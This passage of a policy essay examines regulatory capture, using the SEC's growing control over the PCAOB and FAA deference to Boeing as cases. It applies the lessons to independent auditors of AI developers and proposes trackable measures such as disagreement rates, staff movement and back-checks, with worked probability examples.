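A regulator's and an auditor's reports can match because the regulator deferred to the auditor's interpretation or because it made the auditor adopt its own. An outsider needs dated documents to see who wrote the interpretation first. If the regulator's explanation appears only after the audit and repeats the audit's wording, the regulator probably deferred, as the FAA often did to Boeing. If several auditors rewrite their definitions within weeks of informal guidance from the regulator, the regulator may be dictating them.

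A regulator that rejects very few audits may also have adopted the auditors' reading in place of its own. If a careful regulator would reject 5% of audits, it would have only about a 5% chance of accepting 60 in a row. Such a run could instead mean that the auditors are very good, so the next step is to check how often the regulator examined the raw results itself.

The remedy for deference, described in the last section, is for the regulator to write down its own reading before it sees the auditor's conclusions. To avoid dictating auditors' interpretations, a regulator could collect them before it issues guidance and publish the differences. Auditors would have to apply any binding rule that followed, but they could still say in their reports that a different rule would have led to a different conclusion.

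### Absorbing the PCAOB

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of US public companies, and moved its work into the SEC. Accounting Today's *House tax bill includes provision eliminating PCAOB* reports that the House committee's version allowed one year for the transfer. Bloomberg Government's *Senate GOP Plan Erases Audit Board, Curbs SEC Oversight Fees* (2025) reports that the Senate Banking Committee's June draft also barred the SEC from using transaction fees to pay for the extra staff.

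Supporters of merging the PCAOB into the SEC want fewer overlapping rules. Accounting Today's *White House proposes folding PCAOB into SEC by 2022* quotes an earlier version of the plan, according to which the merger would reduce ambiguity and duplicated powers. The merger would also give Congress more control over the fees that companies pay, because Congress sets the SEC's budget but not the PCAOB's.

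According to Cooley's *The Coming SEC-PCAOB Merger*, opponents replied that the change would shift costs from companies and audit firms to taxpayers. They also expected China to block the SEC from continuing the PCAOB's inspections there, and thought the foreign inspection programme could take years to restore. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, asked for $100 million to take on the work and said he would probably need more, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate's Nonpartisan Referee*. The PCAOB's 2025 budget was about $400 million, so the SEC would inspect less unless a merger removed a great deal of duplication.

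The PCAOB was never fully independent, because the SEC already had powers over it. But it had its own inspectors and rules, and outsiders could see when these differed from the SEC's. After a merger of the two, managers could settle such differences before anyone published them, much as managers at the New York Fed did with Segarra.

The merger failed on a procedural point. The Senate can pass budget bills by a simple majority, but the "Byrd Rule" keeps out provisions that aren't really about the budget. *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate* (Flook, 2025) reports that the Senate parliamentarian ruled on 19 June 2025 that the plan would need 60 votes, which it had almost no chance of getting.

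The SEC has since gained influence over the PCAOB without a merger. In January 2026 it approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% lower than the year before. Eight days later it named a new chairman and three other new members, and kept one existing member. Several other changes followed or came under discussion that year.

- In March the SEC advertised for managers of a new group to investigate violations of auditing standards. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that it may take over the PCAOB's main enforcement role, though the SEC hasn't said so.
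- A senior SEC official said the PCAOB should drop its own rules on auditor independence and use the SEC's, as Business Report's *The SEC may make audits less complicated* describes. He argued that the two sets sometimes conflict.
- In June the PCAOB proposed to stop requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.
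- In August the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks, as Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, reports.

The PCAOB still exists, and as of 1 October it had just revised its own agenda for new standards after consulting the public for the first time (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*). The new members may have reached their views independently, and a government is entitled to appoint people who share its aims. But if the PCAOB adopts the SEC's independence rules and leaves enforcement to the SEC, much of the merger will have happened without the 60 votes.

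The auditor of auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI would face the same pressure. A legislature could protect it by staggering its members' terms, limiting the grounds for removing them, and funding it through a fee that no single agency can cut. The body should also be required to publish any disagreement with the agency above it, so that outsiders notice if the disagreements stop.

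### Measures an outsider can track

Most of these signs are hard to see in a single report, so a board, journalist or legislator should track them over several years. The measures below use records that overseers can publish without revealing how a model works.

| Measure | What to count | Possible sign of consolidation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded disagreement | Thresholds that two bodies interpreted differently before comparing notes | A steady fall | The developer made its wording clearer |
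| Changes after comments | Conclusions the auditor altered after the developer read a draft | Almost all the changes favour the developer | The developer mainly objects to errors that hurt it |
| Staff movement | Job offers and moves between developers, auditors and regulators | Auditors often join a client soon after auditing it | The field is small |
| Shared methods | Conclusions that depend on the same test, definition or AI model | One source lies behind most of them | No other good test exists yet |
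| Back-checks | Errors that a second team finds in both bodies' work | The two bodies keep making the same errors | The cases were unusually hard |

The count of changes after comments should separate facts from conclusions. In its pilot with four developers, METR made minor edits for accuracy and to add information after the companies saw the draft, which is ordinary fact-checking. It would be different if an auditor softened six conclusions after a developer's comments and strengthened none. Because developers rarely complain that a report is too favorable, this result is more fairly compared with the changes that a reviewer from outside the company requests on the same draft than with the 1-in-64 chance that would apply if comments were equally likely to push a conclusion in either direction.

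Staff movement is easy to track only if someone keeps the data. According to RegReport (2017), GAO found that the Federal Reserve had policies on employees moving to and from the financial industry but didn't systematically collect the employment data it needed to apply them. The FDIC had a process for reviewing departing examiners' working papers, but GAO's 2020 report *Bank Supervision* found that it hadn't fully implemented it. An AI auditor could adopt the same idea. If a lead auditor takes a job with a client, a colleague would recheck her last two audits of that company.

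### Why low disagreement proves nothing by itself

Two bodies that disagree in about 5% of cases may be accurate and independent, or they may be much less accurate and usually apply the same reading. Suppose two bodies each err in 2.5% of cases, independently of each other. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens in 2 × 2.5% × 97.5%, or about 4.9%, of cases. Now suppose two other bodies each err in 20% of cases, but apply the same reading and reach the same verdict in 85% of cases. If they err independently and at the same rate in the other 15%, they disagree in 15% × 2 × 20% × 80%, or 4.8%, of all cases.

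| | Accurate and independent | Less accurate, usually sharing a reading |
|---|---|---|
| Each body is wrong | 2.5% | 20% |
| They disagree | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Both are wrong together | 0.06% | 17.6% |

An outsider can't tell these pairs apart from their reports alone, but can do so with back-checks. If a third team rechecks ten randomly chosen cases, it has about an 86% chance of finding at least one error that both members of the second pair made, compared with below 1% for the first pair. The third team should not take its definitions from either body, because it may then repeat their mistake and report no errors.

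Frequent disagreement doesn't prove that oversight is good. Two auditors can argue over trivial wording while sharing a mistaken view of the main danger. Supervisors can also see a problem and fail to act. GAO notes that the Federal Reserve and the FDIC had identified numerous concerns at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as early as 2018 but took no enforcement action before both banks failed in March 2023. Outsiders should therefore also count how many objections received a written answer and how many led to a change.

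Back-checks work best when the third team can establish what is true, but no measurement can establish what a vague threshold means. To detect a change in interpretation, the board can write 20 short hypothetical cases that plausible readings of the threshold would decide differently, such as a model that finishes a long task only because a program restarts it. The auditor answers them before its staff start working on site at the developer, and again a year later. For comparison, an auditor that hasn't worked there answers them on the same two dates.

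Suppose the embedded auditor agrees with the developer on 9 cases at first and 17 a year later, while the other auditor goes from 9 to 10. The developer's arguments probably haven't become much more persuasive to outsiders, so most of the embedded auditor's change must come from its time inside the company. It may have learned facts that justify the new answers, or it may have absorbed the company's way of thinking. The board can give the embedded auditor's reasons, and any confidential facts behind them, to a cleared member of the other auditor's staff. If she finds them convincing, the embedded auditor has probably learned facts that justify its new answers. If not, the board should send in a new team and have it write down its own reading before it meets the developer's staff.
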